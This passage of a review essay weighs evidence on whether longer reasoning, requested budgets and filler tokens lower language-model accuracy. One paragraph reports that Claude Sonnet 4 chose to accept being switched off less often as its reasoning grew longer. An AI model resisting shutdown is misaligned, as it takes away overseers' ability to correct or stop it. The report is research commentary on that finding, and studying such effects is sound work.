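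On MATH-500, for the 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer trace was correct 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 points less often to no difference. Within that family, the longer trace was correct 1.9 points more often. For models without reasoning training, it was correct 0.4 points more often, which is well within the margin of error. Wang and Reid also had Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the judging on 6,065 pairs, including every pair in which exactly one trace was right. In this check, the longer trace was correct 0.7 points less often for the 14 reasoning models covered outside the DeepSeek family and 3.2 points more often for those within it.

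They compare the −0.5 points with Qwen3-4B's raw correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy. The first is a difference in accuracy averaged over 13 models and the second is a correlation for a single model, so the gap between them does not measure how much of the effect disappeared. But a clear tendency for longer traces to be wrong more often became a difference of about one answer in 200, so most of the tendency seems to come from how the attempts went and not from the number of tokens.

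This result is also relevant to the replies that defend the added-computation account. If every further token added a substantial risk of error or drew attention away from the relevant text, the longer trace in each pair should have been noticeably less accurate. Any such effect was small at the lengths that models reach by themselves on MATH-500, but it might still reduce accuracy in traces many times longer.

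The pairing probably also removes some harmful content, though this is harder to determine. A model might subtract, reach the correct answer of 252, doubt it, switch to counting cases and end with a wrong total. That trace is long and wrong because of what the model wrote after its first answer. No short trace subtracts, doubts and recounts, so the long one has no partner and drops out of the comparison. A change of plan can be a sign that an attempt was already failing, but it can also be how further reasoning ruins a good one. Holding the plan constant excludes both cases. The judge may also have excluded long traces in which a slip changed the later steps, because those steps no longer matched.

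The experiment therefore shows that using more tokens on one approach lowers accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show what happens when a model uses the tokens to abandon that approach. Wang and Reid say the apparent penalty for overthinking disappears once the plan is held fixed. That is right about length, but it goes too far if overthinking includes reconsidering the plan.

They also examined what the longer trace in each pair added. A language model that was not told which trace was correct labelled the added text as, for example, restating, elaborating, checking or testing a value. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer trace was correct than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when it was correct, both in the DeepSeek family and among the other reasoning models. This favours the content account over one based purely on length, since additions of the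 same size went with different results. But this is still a correlation, and a model may be more inclined to check its work in attempts that are going well.

### Stopping a trace and asking for the answer

Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and asked the model for an answer, which makes it possible to compare answers from different points in the same trace. If the model answers correctly from the first half of a trace and wrongly from the whole, it lost the correct answer in the second half. Both answers come from the same attempt, so the difference cannot be due to one attempt having gone better than another.

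Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, shortened the traces of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with its full trace, it still got nearly half right from the first quarter of the trace, about three-quarters from the first half, and over 90% from the first three-quarters. With a shortened trace, it also correctly answered some questions it had previously got wrong. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that redundant steps sometimes mislead the model, although a second try at a failed question will occasionally succeed by chance.

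Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, asked models for an answer after every step of a trace. They distinguish overthinking that only wastes tokens, where a model continues past a correct answer and keeps it, from overthinking where the model loses the correct answer. Most of their models answer questions about images, but they found the same pattern in two text-only models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen3 was right at the end of 58.3% of its traces. If it had stopped each trace at its first correct answer, it would have scored 91.7%, after an average of 30 steps instead of 373. So in a third of the traces, it gave a correct answer at some point but a wrong one at the end.

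Stopping a model this way requires knowing the correct answer, so Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't require it. The rule stops a trace once the model's answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Average accuracy was 66.5% with full traces, 64.3% when the rule required five unchanged steps, and 63.2% when it required two. The rule cut the traces by about half or more, but it kept the model from reaching a right answer more often than it kept the model from abandoning one.

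### Lucky guesses and the best moment in hindsight

The score of 91.7% counts a trace as solved if the model answers correctly at any of its stopping points, and a model gets many chances to do that. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses afresh at each of ten stopping points. Its last guess is right 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

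1 − 0.75^10 = 94%.

Crediting the model with its first correct guess would make it seem that further reasoning had lowered accuracy by 69 points, even though the reasoning had no effect. The exaggeration is smaller in a real trace, because answers at neighbouring points are more alike than independent guesses, but it remains.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation. Guessing should succeed more often on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, yet models lost a correct answer in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of open-ended cases. This is good evidence against blind guessing, but weaker evidence against a more likely kind of luck, in which the model is about equally likely to give either of two answers. The questions in the two formats may also differ in difficulty.

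In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by drawing 16 answers at every stopping point to estimate its accuracy. They used 16 traces per question, with six open models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. On average, 64.3% of a trace's tokens came after its accuracy first peaked, and its final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

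Even this figure is too high, because chance has usually raised the highest of many estimates. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the loss with fewer answers per stopping point, it was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8 and 9.34 with 12. All four figures lie close to the curve 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers at each point. Guan and colleagues do not extend the curve, but if it continued to hold, a loss of about 7 points would remain even with a very large number of answers.

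Even if accuracy were measured perfectly, a drop from the peak would not by itself show a downward trend, because any curve that fluctuates is likely to end below its highest point. For example, a trace whose accuracy goes from 50% to 70%, then to 40%, then to 60% ends ten points below its peak but ten points above where it started.

A fairer comparison gives every trace for a question the same limit. Guan and colleagues calculated that the best limit for each question would have raised average accuracy from 72.3% to about 76%, while the best stopping point for each trace would have raised it to about 81%. More than half of the apparent loss therefore depends on how a particular trace unfolds, and a limit shared by all traces for a question would not have prevented it. The 76% also benefits from hindsight, because they chose each limit using the same traces they scored it on. When they removed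 the reasoning, the same models averaged 36%.

The loss was 1.83 points on MATH-500, 4.88 on competition mathematics, 12.42 on programming and 16.98 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, where lucky guesses are easiest. The small difference that Wang and Reid found might not carry over to other tasks, because their main result comes from MATH-500, where Guan and colleagues found the smallest loss.

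After these corrections, the studies still give some support to step 2. A model that kept every right answer it reached would show almost no loss once measurement error was removed, and these models probably show more than that. This counts against free disposal in individual traces. It does not show that models would do better on average with less reasoning, and the stopping rule Caldarella and colleagues tested made them do worse.

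### Self-doubt and the word "wait"

Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 cases in which a DeepSeek model went from a right answer to a wrong one on competition problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 tokens it had decided that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a different valid method and made a mistake applying it. The researchers attributed the remaining 10 to deterioration in the text itself.

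They had lengthened these traces by inserting "Wait", which prompts a model to reconsider what it has just written, so rejections may be less common when a model continues unprompted. As a check, they examined 312 traces that were long without any insertion and found that accuracy fell similarly with length. That check is open to the objection about getting stuck, because the model itself determined how long those traces were.

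Caldarella and colleagues had a language model sort 4,842 lost answers from the image tasks by type of mistake. Faulty logic and misread images were the main causes, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, but later changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation implied that herring would increase. These figures make it less plausible that the losses are mostly small calculation errors, but they do not rule out accumulated noise, because random slips can affect logic as well as arithmetic.

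When a model writes that its answer is probably wrong and then changes it, the written doubt may have caused the change, since later passes take that sentence as input. Or the model may have written the doubt because the problem and the text so far already made another answer seem likely, in which case it might have changed its answer anyway. Counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" cannot separate these possibilities. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found twice as many of these words in wrong responses as in right ones. But wrong responses also tend to be longer, so they would contain more of these words even if the model used them at the same rate.

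Ding and colleagues then stopped a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters from producing "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". On MATH-500, its average response shrank by about a third, from 3,760 tokens to 2,547, and its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. Ding and colleagues report that average accuracy over six mathematics tests went from 43.9% to 44.0%, but the six scores they list average 41.5% before and 40.9% after. The model lost 1.5 to 1.7 points on four of the tests and gained 0.8 and 1.8 on the other two. By either set of averages, its accuracy changed little.

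The result shows that this model could do nearly as well without these words and much of the text that usually follows them. In a separate test, inserting a single "wait" made the model about 100 times as likely to write the word again over the next 20 tokens, so one expression of doubt can lead to a long series of them.

Removing the words did not clearly improve accuracy, so the experiment does not show that they were doing harm. Nor does it show that checking is useless, because a model that cannot write "wait" can still write "let me verify this", and Wang and Reid found more checking in the longer traces that outperformed shorter ones. The experiment also changed both the content and the length of the responses, so each account can explain the result. The missing tokens may have repeated what the model had already worked out, or the computation they added may no longer have been needed.

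The limit on response length also makes the result harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues allowed at most 8,192 tokens per response, and on AIME 2024 the model averaged 7,410 without suppression, so many of its responses must have hit the limit. When the words were suppressed, the share of failures due to excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. The model may therefore have kept some of its accuracy by finishing answers it would otherwise have left incomplete, which could have hidden a real loss from doing less checking. With a much higher limit, suppressing the same words might have reduced accuracy more.

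## Raising the reasoning budget on tasks with distractors and misleading features

A model that is stuck tends to write more, so sorting its traces by length cannot show that further reasoning lowers accuracy. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the reasoning budget themselves and comparing accuracy across budgets. Gema and colleagues did so in 2025 with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, mostly on tasks containing information that could mislead. They also sampled traces of natural length on the same tasks, and the two methods often gave different results.

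### Requested budgets and natural lengths

In the controlled set-up, Gema and colleagues gave Claude and the open models a budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 16,384 tokens, along with a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". They also instructed the models, in capital letters, to use all of their thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high effort settings. The models did not match the requested budgets closely, but they wrote more when the budget was larger.

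In the natural set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and mentioned no budget. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared average accuracy across the five ranks. Every rank covers the same questions, but confusion on a particular attempt could still cause both a long trace and a wrong answer.

The same objection does not apply to the controlled set-up, because each accuracy figure there averages all the answers that a model gave under one requested budget. A confused model may still write more under a fixed budget, but if one trace under the 4,096-token budget runs to 6,000 tokens and is wrong, while another stops at 2,000 and is right, both count towards the same average. Confusion can lower accuracy at a larger budget only if the larger budget makes confusion more common, and in that case asking for more reasoning has lowered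 accuracy.

### Counting two objects

In one prompt, the model has a board game and a video game and must calculate how many games there are. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that the games are imported, a 61% probability that they came from certain friends, and a friend's claim that the total is very unlikely to exceed 38 and very likely divisible by 2. The answer is 2, as it is for all 2,500 questions of this kind, each of which has one to five distractors.

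These are the questions on which Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The table shows how accuracy changed for all nine models as reasoning got longer.

| Models | Larger requested budget | Longer trace at natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| o3 and o3-mini | Stayed near 100% | Stayed near 100% |
| o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell with several distractors |
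| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose at first, then levelled off | Fell |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell sharply |

With five distractors, R1 was right in 70% of its shortest traces and 30% of its longest, but requesting larger budgets produced no such decline. Only the Claude models became less accurate both with larger requested budgets and with naturally longer traces. For Qwen3 and QwQ, the two methods gave opposite trends, so the decline at natural lengths is probably due in good part to attempts that were already going badly. o3's accuracy may have stayed steady partly because its traces were shorter than those of Opus 4 and R1.

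A second set of 2,500 questions had snippets of Python code as distractors. Opus 4's accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80% as its reasoning budget grew. o3 became more accurate at higher effort, although it did worse than Opus 4 overall. R1's accuracy hardly changed.

When Gema and colleagues instead inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every budget and never dropped by more than about 2 percentage points. Reasoning at length about a trivial question is therefore not harmful in itself. A distractor apparently has to look relevant to the calculation to lower accuracy.

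A familiar framing can also mislead models. In one question, they are told that a room of n people has a 50.7% chance of containing at least two who share a birthday, and are then asked how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 often wrote that the question resembled the birthday paradox and tried to apply its mathematics, and both became less accurate with larger budgets. Adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think this is because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise.

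The question about games shows how longer reasoning can lead a model away from an easy answer. Opus 4 answered 2 with reasoning switched off and 26 with a budget of 16,384 tokens. While reasoning, it considered the answer 2 more than once, but it also wrote that the percentages "might be hinting at something more complex", looked for an even number below 38, and settled on 13 × 2.

### Predicting grades

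The grade task, unlike the riddle-like counting questions, uses real data from a survey of university students. For each of 500 students, a model receives the daily hours of study, sleep, social life, extracurricular activities and physical activity, along with stress level and gender, and predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Of these features, study hours correlate most strongly with the true grades, at 0.73.

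Without reasoning, Opus 4 gave only slightly too much weight to features other than study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and its errors increased. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got steadily worse with larger budgets. Qwen3-32B got better, while Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 had flat or noisy results. When reasoning length was not controlled, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed a clear decline as reasoning got longer.

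One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, spent 9 on physical activity and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both traces, the model reasoned that nine hours of exercise and too little sleep would exhaust the student. But in several of the records that Gema and colleagues print, including this one, the daily hours add up to exactly 24, so "physical activity" may include whatever time was left over rather than only exercise. The model treated the total as a sign that the figures made sense.

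When the prompt also contained 8 or 16 other students with their grades as worked examples, every model made smaller errors, and only o3-mini still got worse with more reasoning. Opus 4 typically looked for the most similar student among the examples and started from that student's grade.

The examples help only if they resemble the case at hand. Gema and colleagues also built a version of the data in which more study goes with higher grades overall but with lower grades within each group of students. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points with examples from the right group and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from another group. These errors stayed about the same whether the models reasoned for 100 tokens or 20,000, so longer reasoning neither corrected for bad examples nor made the models less accurate when the examples were good.

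### Logic puzzles

The third task consists of 200 puzzles about people standing in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, flower and so on. The model has to combine dozens of clues to work out, for example, where the supporter of a certain football team is standing. At natural lengths, all nine models were less accurate in their longer traces. They mostly worked through the clues in order in the short traces, but in the long ones they tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed sound deductions.

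The controlled results are much less clear, and the paper describes them inconsistently. In the main text, Opus 4 improves, declines and then recovers as the budget grows, while R1 declines on puzzles of every size. In the appendix, all the Claude models and o3-mini improve, and R1's results are flat or noisy. o3's results are noisy on most puzzle sizes, but it improves on the largest puzzles, which contain no distracting clues.

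Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own reasoning length than when they are given a budget. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote their longest traces when they were already stuck. If further reasoning led models from sound deductions to wrong answers, requesting more of it should have lowered accuracy more consistently. The puzzle results are therefore weak evidence for step 2 of the argument.

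### Where larger budgets did no harm

On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed about the same at every budget. One of the sets, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant information much like the distractors in the counting task. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, fewer than on the counting questions, so the result doesn't show what would happen in longer traces. Gema and colleagues also tried nine tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones in earlier research. More reasoning mostly improved accuracy on these tasks or left it unchanged.

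They also asked models questions with no correct answer, such as whether they would accept being switched off. As Sonnet 4's reasoning got longer, the share of cases in which it chose the accepting answer fell from 60% to 47%. In its long traces, it often questioned whether its stated preference was genuine. o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, while R1's stayed at 71% to 72%. Most of the other 14 tests of this kind gave flat or noisy results.

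### What a budget request adds to the prompt

Requesting more reasoning also changes the prompt. A person told to spend an hour working out how many games they own would suspect a trick, and a request for 16,384 tokens may affect a model similarly. In the trace that ended in 26, Opus 4 took the instruction to "calculate" as a sign that the question was harder than it looked. The budget request could encourage that suspicion and so lower accuracy, even if the extra tokens were harmless.

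The comparison with no reasoning is also imperfect because models could still reason in their visible answers. The prompt in that condition told them not to think and to answer directly, but when Opus 4 correctly answered the question about games, it first listed the given information and explained over several lines why the answer was 2.

To reduce the pressure, Gema and colleagues ran a third version in which they gave the model a budget but told it that it need not use all of it. The Claude models still became less accurate on the counting questions with distracting mathematics. On the grade task, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined less than before, so the insistent wording may explain part of the original result on that task.

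For the Claude models on distracting mathematics, accuracy falls with longer reasoning in both main set-ups. The prompt never changes at natural lengths, so its wording cannot explain the decline there. Getting stuck on particular attempts cannot explain the decline between requested budgets. Two separate causes could still have produced the two declines, but a real effect of longer reasoning is the simpler explanation. This is the most convincing case of falling accuracy in the paper.

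An effort setting can raise the reasoning budget without changing the wording of the prompt. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, used one to test o3 on stories about what one character believes another believes. On the hardest set, accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest, but it barely changed on two easier sets.

But they limited output to 2,048 tokens on every model that supported a limit. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Most of R1's wrong answers on the hardest set were about that long, so many of them were probably unfinished. If the limit also applied to o3, high effort may have lowered accuracy by leaving no room for an answer.

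Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, directly tested whether the wording used to stop a model's reasoning affected its answers. They used sentences such as "Some boys play", which usually suggests that not all boys play but is also true if they all do. They stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after a set number of tokens, either with a phrase that mentioned limited time or with only the end-of-reasoning marker. After 1,024 tokens, the model chose the "not all" reading less often than it did without reasoning. The drop was 21.8 points with the phrase and 24.4 points with only the marker, so the wording made little difference.

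After 128 tokens of reasoning, the model chose the "not all" reading of "some" 37.2 points more often than without reasoning, but longer reasoning can reverse this shift. With full-length reasoning, 30 of 40 open models moved towards the literal reading of "some" or "or", as did GPT-5, while DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way on "some". Neither reading is wrong, so the reversal is not a fall in accuracy.

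### Tests of newer models

Gema and colleagues tested only models from 2025, and current models are far more capable. Studies from 2026 varied reasoning effort on newer models but used other tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would still answer 26.

Some studies found that accuracy rose or barely changed. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised its accuracy by 20.6 points, and medium and high effort kept it nearly perfect on all but the longest chains. This result for long deduction is better than the one from the logic puzzles, but these problems have a simpler structure.

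*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked models which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 93.7% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but fell from 93.1% to 92.9% for Grok 4.3.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort usually helped overall on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computing tasks, but all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. Some of these failures would also occur if a model tried the same task twice at the same effort, so the finding does not by itself show that higher effort did harm.

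*CaveBench* (2026), in which models reason about physical mechanisms shown in images, shows a clearer decline. The prompts, images and initial output limits stayed the same while the effort setting changed. Going from low to high effort raised the accuracy of a model called Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered that of a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0% (from 31 to 16 correct answers out of 200). The paper suggests that greater effort may lead a model to consider more details of an image without ensuring that it reads them correctly. This possible explanation resembles the one for the counting errors.

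Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found harm from switching reasoning on but not from adding more. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. Each question also has an altered version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies and the obvious answer is correct.

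With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were about as accurate on the original questions as with it off, but they got at most 22% of the altered ones right. For GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on widened the accuracy gap between the two versions from 3 points to 57. Raising the budget from 256 tokens to 16,384 changed the gap by no more than 5 points for any model. For some of these models, the budget is only an upper limit, and such short questions may not have needed much of it, so reasoning length may have varied far less than the budgets did.

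Other comparisons suggest that reasoning helps some models resist distraction but not others. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models could ignore stray instructions inside reference text. Reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, while larger models could benefit.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to graduate economics questions and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herrings reduced their accuracy as much as they did for models that cannot reason. Because the comparison is between different models, it cannot show how more reasoning would affect any one model.

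Accuracy therefore still falls as reasoning effort increases in some newer models, but in many others it rises or stays level. One well-controlled decline is enough to support step 2 of the argument, but the rest of the argument depends on what causes the decline.

### Errors that match the trace

The best evidence that the content of the reasoning causes these errors is that the wrong answers match what the models write. Opus 4 wrote about the 13% and the divisibility by 2, and then answered 26. In another task, it wrote about sleep and exhaustion, and its predictions for 500 students came to follow sleep and stress more closely. Random errors could have weakened the link between its predictions and study hours, but they would probably not have strengthened the link with sleep.

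*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in models that answer questions about images. The models were much more likely to have mentioned the distractor when they answered wrongly.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that, on factual questions, more reasoning left the accuracy of most models roughly unchanged but often led them to answer when they would otherwise have declined. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, 95% of the new errors on one test were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. In one trace, the model first suggested that an award "maybe" dated from 2005, then added invented details and became fairly sure of the date.

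The paper also reports that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and concludes that it came earlier. But reasoning was over eight times as long at high effort. If the traces with wrong answers grew by as much, the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens, and far more text followed it.

None of this settles whether the words in the reasoning caused the errors. A number in the prompt might distract the model's internal processing, which then produces both the sentences about the number and the wrong answer. In that case, removing those sentences would not necessarily prevent the error. The extra tokens would do harm by giving the model more opportunities to process the distractor, rather than through their content.

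Measurements of attention fit both readings. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on Gema and colleagues' questions with distracting mathematics. The model paid much more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. So the distractor affected the model's internal processing, but a model that is writing about the 13% will naturally attend to it.

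Lee and colleagues also repeated the natural set-up on other tasks, with and without distractors. On two of the four tasks, longer traces were more accurate without a distractor and less accurate with one. Distractors that resembled the question were associated with longer traces and lower accuracy, but longer distractors did not lead to longer traces. A misleading distractor may therefore be a common cause of longer traces and lower accuracy, since it gives the model more to write about and also makes a wrong answer more likely.

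The effect of further reasoning clearly depends on what the prompt says, since remarks about philosophy did no harm and worked examples repaired the grade predictions. Defenders of the added-computation account can accept this, because their claim is about reasoning tokens. They can say that more processing of a misleading prompt produces more misleading results, whatever words the model writes in the meantime. But they must then give up free disposal, since Opus 4 evidently did not discard computation that was making its answers worse.

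There is some reason to doubt that the words merely reflect what is happening inside the model. Once Opus 4 had written 26 as a hypothesis, every later pass took that number as input. The filler experiments by He and colleagues showed that models rely heavily on the content of their finished traces, at least in mathematics. But those problems were hard enough to need a trace. Opus 4 could count two games with hardly any reasoning, so it may have depended less on what it had written.

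Gema and colleagues controlled how much the models wrote but let them choose the words, so length and content changed together. An experimenter could separate the two by putting meaningless text, such as thousands of dots, after the same misleading questions. If Opus 4 still lost ten points, we could explain the loss without referring to the wording of its traces. If it kept correctly answering 2, the extra processing that dots provide could not fully explain the loss seen with ordinary reasoning.

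## Adding computation without words through filler tokens and looped networks

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after a question, give a model more computation but no reasoning to read. If extra computation can only help or do nothing, accuracy should never fall as the row gets longer. Looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly before answering, allow a stricter test because they add computation without adding text. Accuracy has fallen in both kinds of experiment, mostly by small amounts with filler tokens, but it collapses in some looped networks.

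### Dots and pause tokens before 2025

For several years, filler tokens seemed to help only models trained with them. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Lanham and colleagues found a gain from using dots as filler, and Pfau and colleagues' small network improved only after special training.

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal and colleagues (2024) gave models a special "pause" token. The model learns a vector for this token during training, as it does for every word, and later receives a series of pause tokens before it has to answer. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots*, models trained with pause tokens from their initial training improved on a range of benchmarks, while those given the tokens only in fine-tuning had mixed results.

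These early results provide little evidence about step 1 of the argument, which allows extra computation to have no effect. Only a decline in accuracy counts against that step, and the only declines among these results were the two small ones that Lanham and colleagues saw with dots.

### Counting to a thousand

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many newer models benefit from filler without special training. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, a new problem, and the numbers from 1 to some limit as filler. Greenblatt instructed the models to reply with only the answer and, for Claude models, started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not reason first.

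The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set of problems, which were randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Counting to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| Opus 4 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
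| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | – |

The four Claude models gained far more from counting to 100 than chance could explain. It is less clear that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 got worse between counting to 100 and counting to 1,000. The test evidently used 600 problems, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/600. Greenblatt's problem-by-problem comparison gives p-values for the gains that imply standard errors of about 1.8 points for Opus 4.5 and 1.6 for Sonnet 4.5. If the comparison between 100 and 1,000 has similar errors, the drops of 3.2 and 3.3 points are about 1.8 and 2.0 standard errors, which chance could fairly easily produce.

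The declines are clearer on the other set, 907 mostly easy competition problems, for which Greenblatt extended the filler to 3,000 numbers. Opus 4 scored 37.0% without filler, 44.0% when counting to 300 and 40.6% when counting to 3,000. Sonnet 4 scored 30.2%, 35.5% and 32.6%. By the same method, the drops from 300 to 3,000 are about 2.8 standard errors for Opus 4 and 2.5 for Sonnet 4, so they are probably real. Accuracy followed an inverted U in both models, and was still higher with 3,000 numbers than with none. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed between 300 and 3,000, so even closely related models don't all show the decline.

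GPT-4.1 is a rare case in which long filler made a model less accurate than no filler. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 15.8% to 11.0%, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors even if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, which overstates the uncertainty. Its accuracy on the competition problems stayed at about 20% throughout.

Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points on arithmetic when the filler was counting to 100, a drop too large to be due to chance. But it gained 7 points on the competition problems with counting to 300, and 15 points on arithmetic when Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times instead of counting. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nearly 14 points on arithmetic with counting to 100. The drop was therefore specific to one model with one combination of problem and filler. Numbers between an arithmetic problem and its answer might lead a model to use the wrong numbers or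 disrupt the format of its reply, and neither problem would come from the added computation itself.

Announcing the filler in the prompt might itself raise accuracy by encouraging a model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. Accuracy was 45.2% with neither the announcement nor the filler, 45.8% with the announcement alone, and 50.4% with the filler alone. Calling the filler numbers "distractor tokens" made no difference. The gain therefore came from the filler tokens themselves.

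Repeating the problem also gives the model extra tokens, but these are relevant to the task. Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy rose from 46.2% with one copy of the problem to 60.4% with ten, and was 59.9% with forty. Forty copies probably take more than a thousand tokens, so length alone did not noticeably harm this model.

### Partial results at the filler positions

*Reading Between the Dots*, by Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks. In one, the model adds a recalled fact to a given number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and in another it adds two recalled facts. The other two require the model to give a letter in a recalled name and the value at the end of a short chain of equations. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the filler the paper highlights for each task.

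| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was given an easier version of the equations. Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks, which would be expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

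Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, levelled off, and then fell at very long lengths. The paper gives exact figures for the gains but describes the decline only in general terms, so Greenblatt's numbers are better evidence that too much filler lowers accuracy. On the task with one recalled fact, DeepSeek V3's accuracy was still about 72% with up to 500 filler items.

Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the network computes while it processes the dots. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at a given layer and position to rank the tokens that vector most favours. Suppose the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6). The first number tends to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answers correctly, the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When it answers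 wrongly, the two numbers are usually there but the sum is missing.

A number that researchers can read from a vector may play no part in the model's answer. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on one question but replaced its stored values at the dots with those from the other question. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer.

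They also ran a more selective version on sums of two facts, with 50 dots. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. The model evidently used particular dots to hold particular numbers.

On the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately. The filler seemed to spread the ordinary single-pass computation over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theoretical contrast between parallel work on filler and sequential work through written results.

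These findings also suggest how filler could do harm. With filler present, the answer position drew less on the question and more on the dots. In DeepSeek V3's 40th layer, the share of attention going directly to the question fell from 15.8% to 3% or 4%. A model that relies on the dots can go wrong if they hold the wrong values. When Brauer and colleagues swapped the stored vectors between equation problems, the answer changed in 35% of cases but became the other problem's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes just spoiled the original answer. The attention measurements are also some evidence against a simple version of the context-dilution reply, since accuracy rose even though the question received much less direct attention.

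### Whether counting is empty

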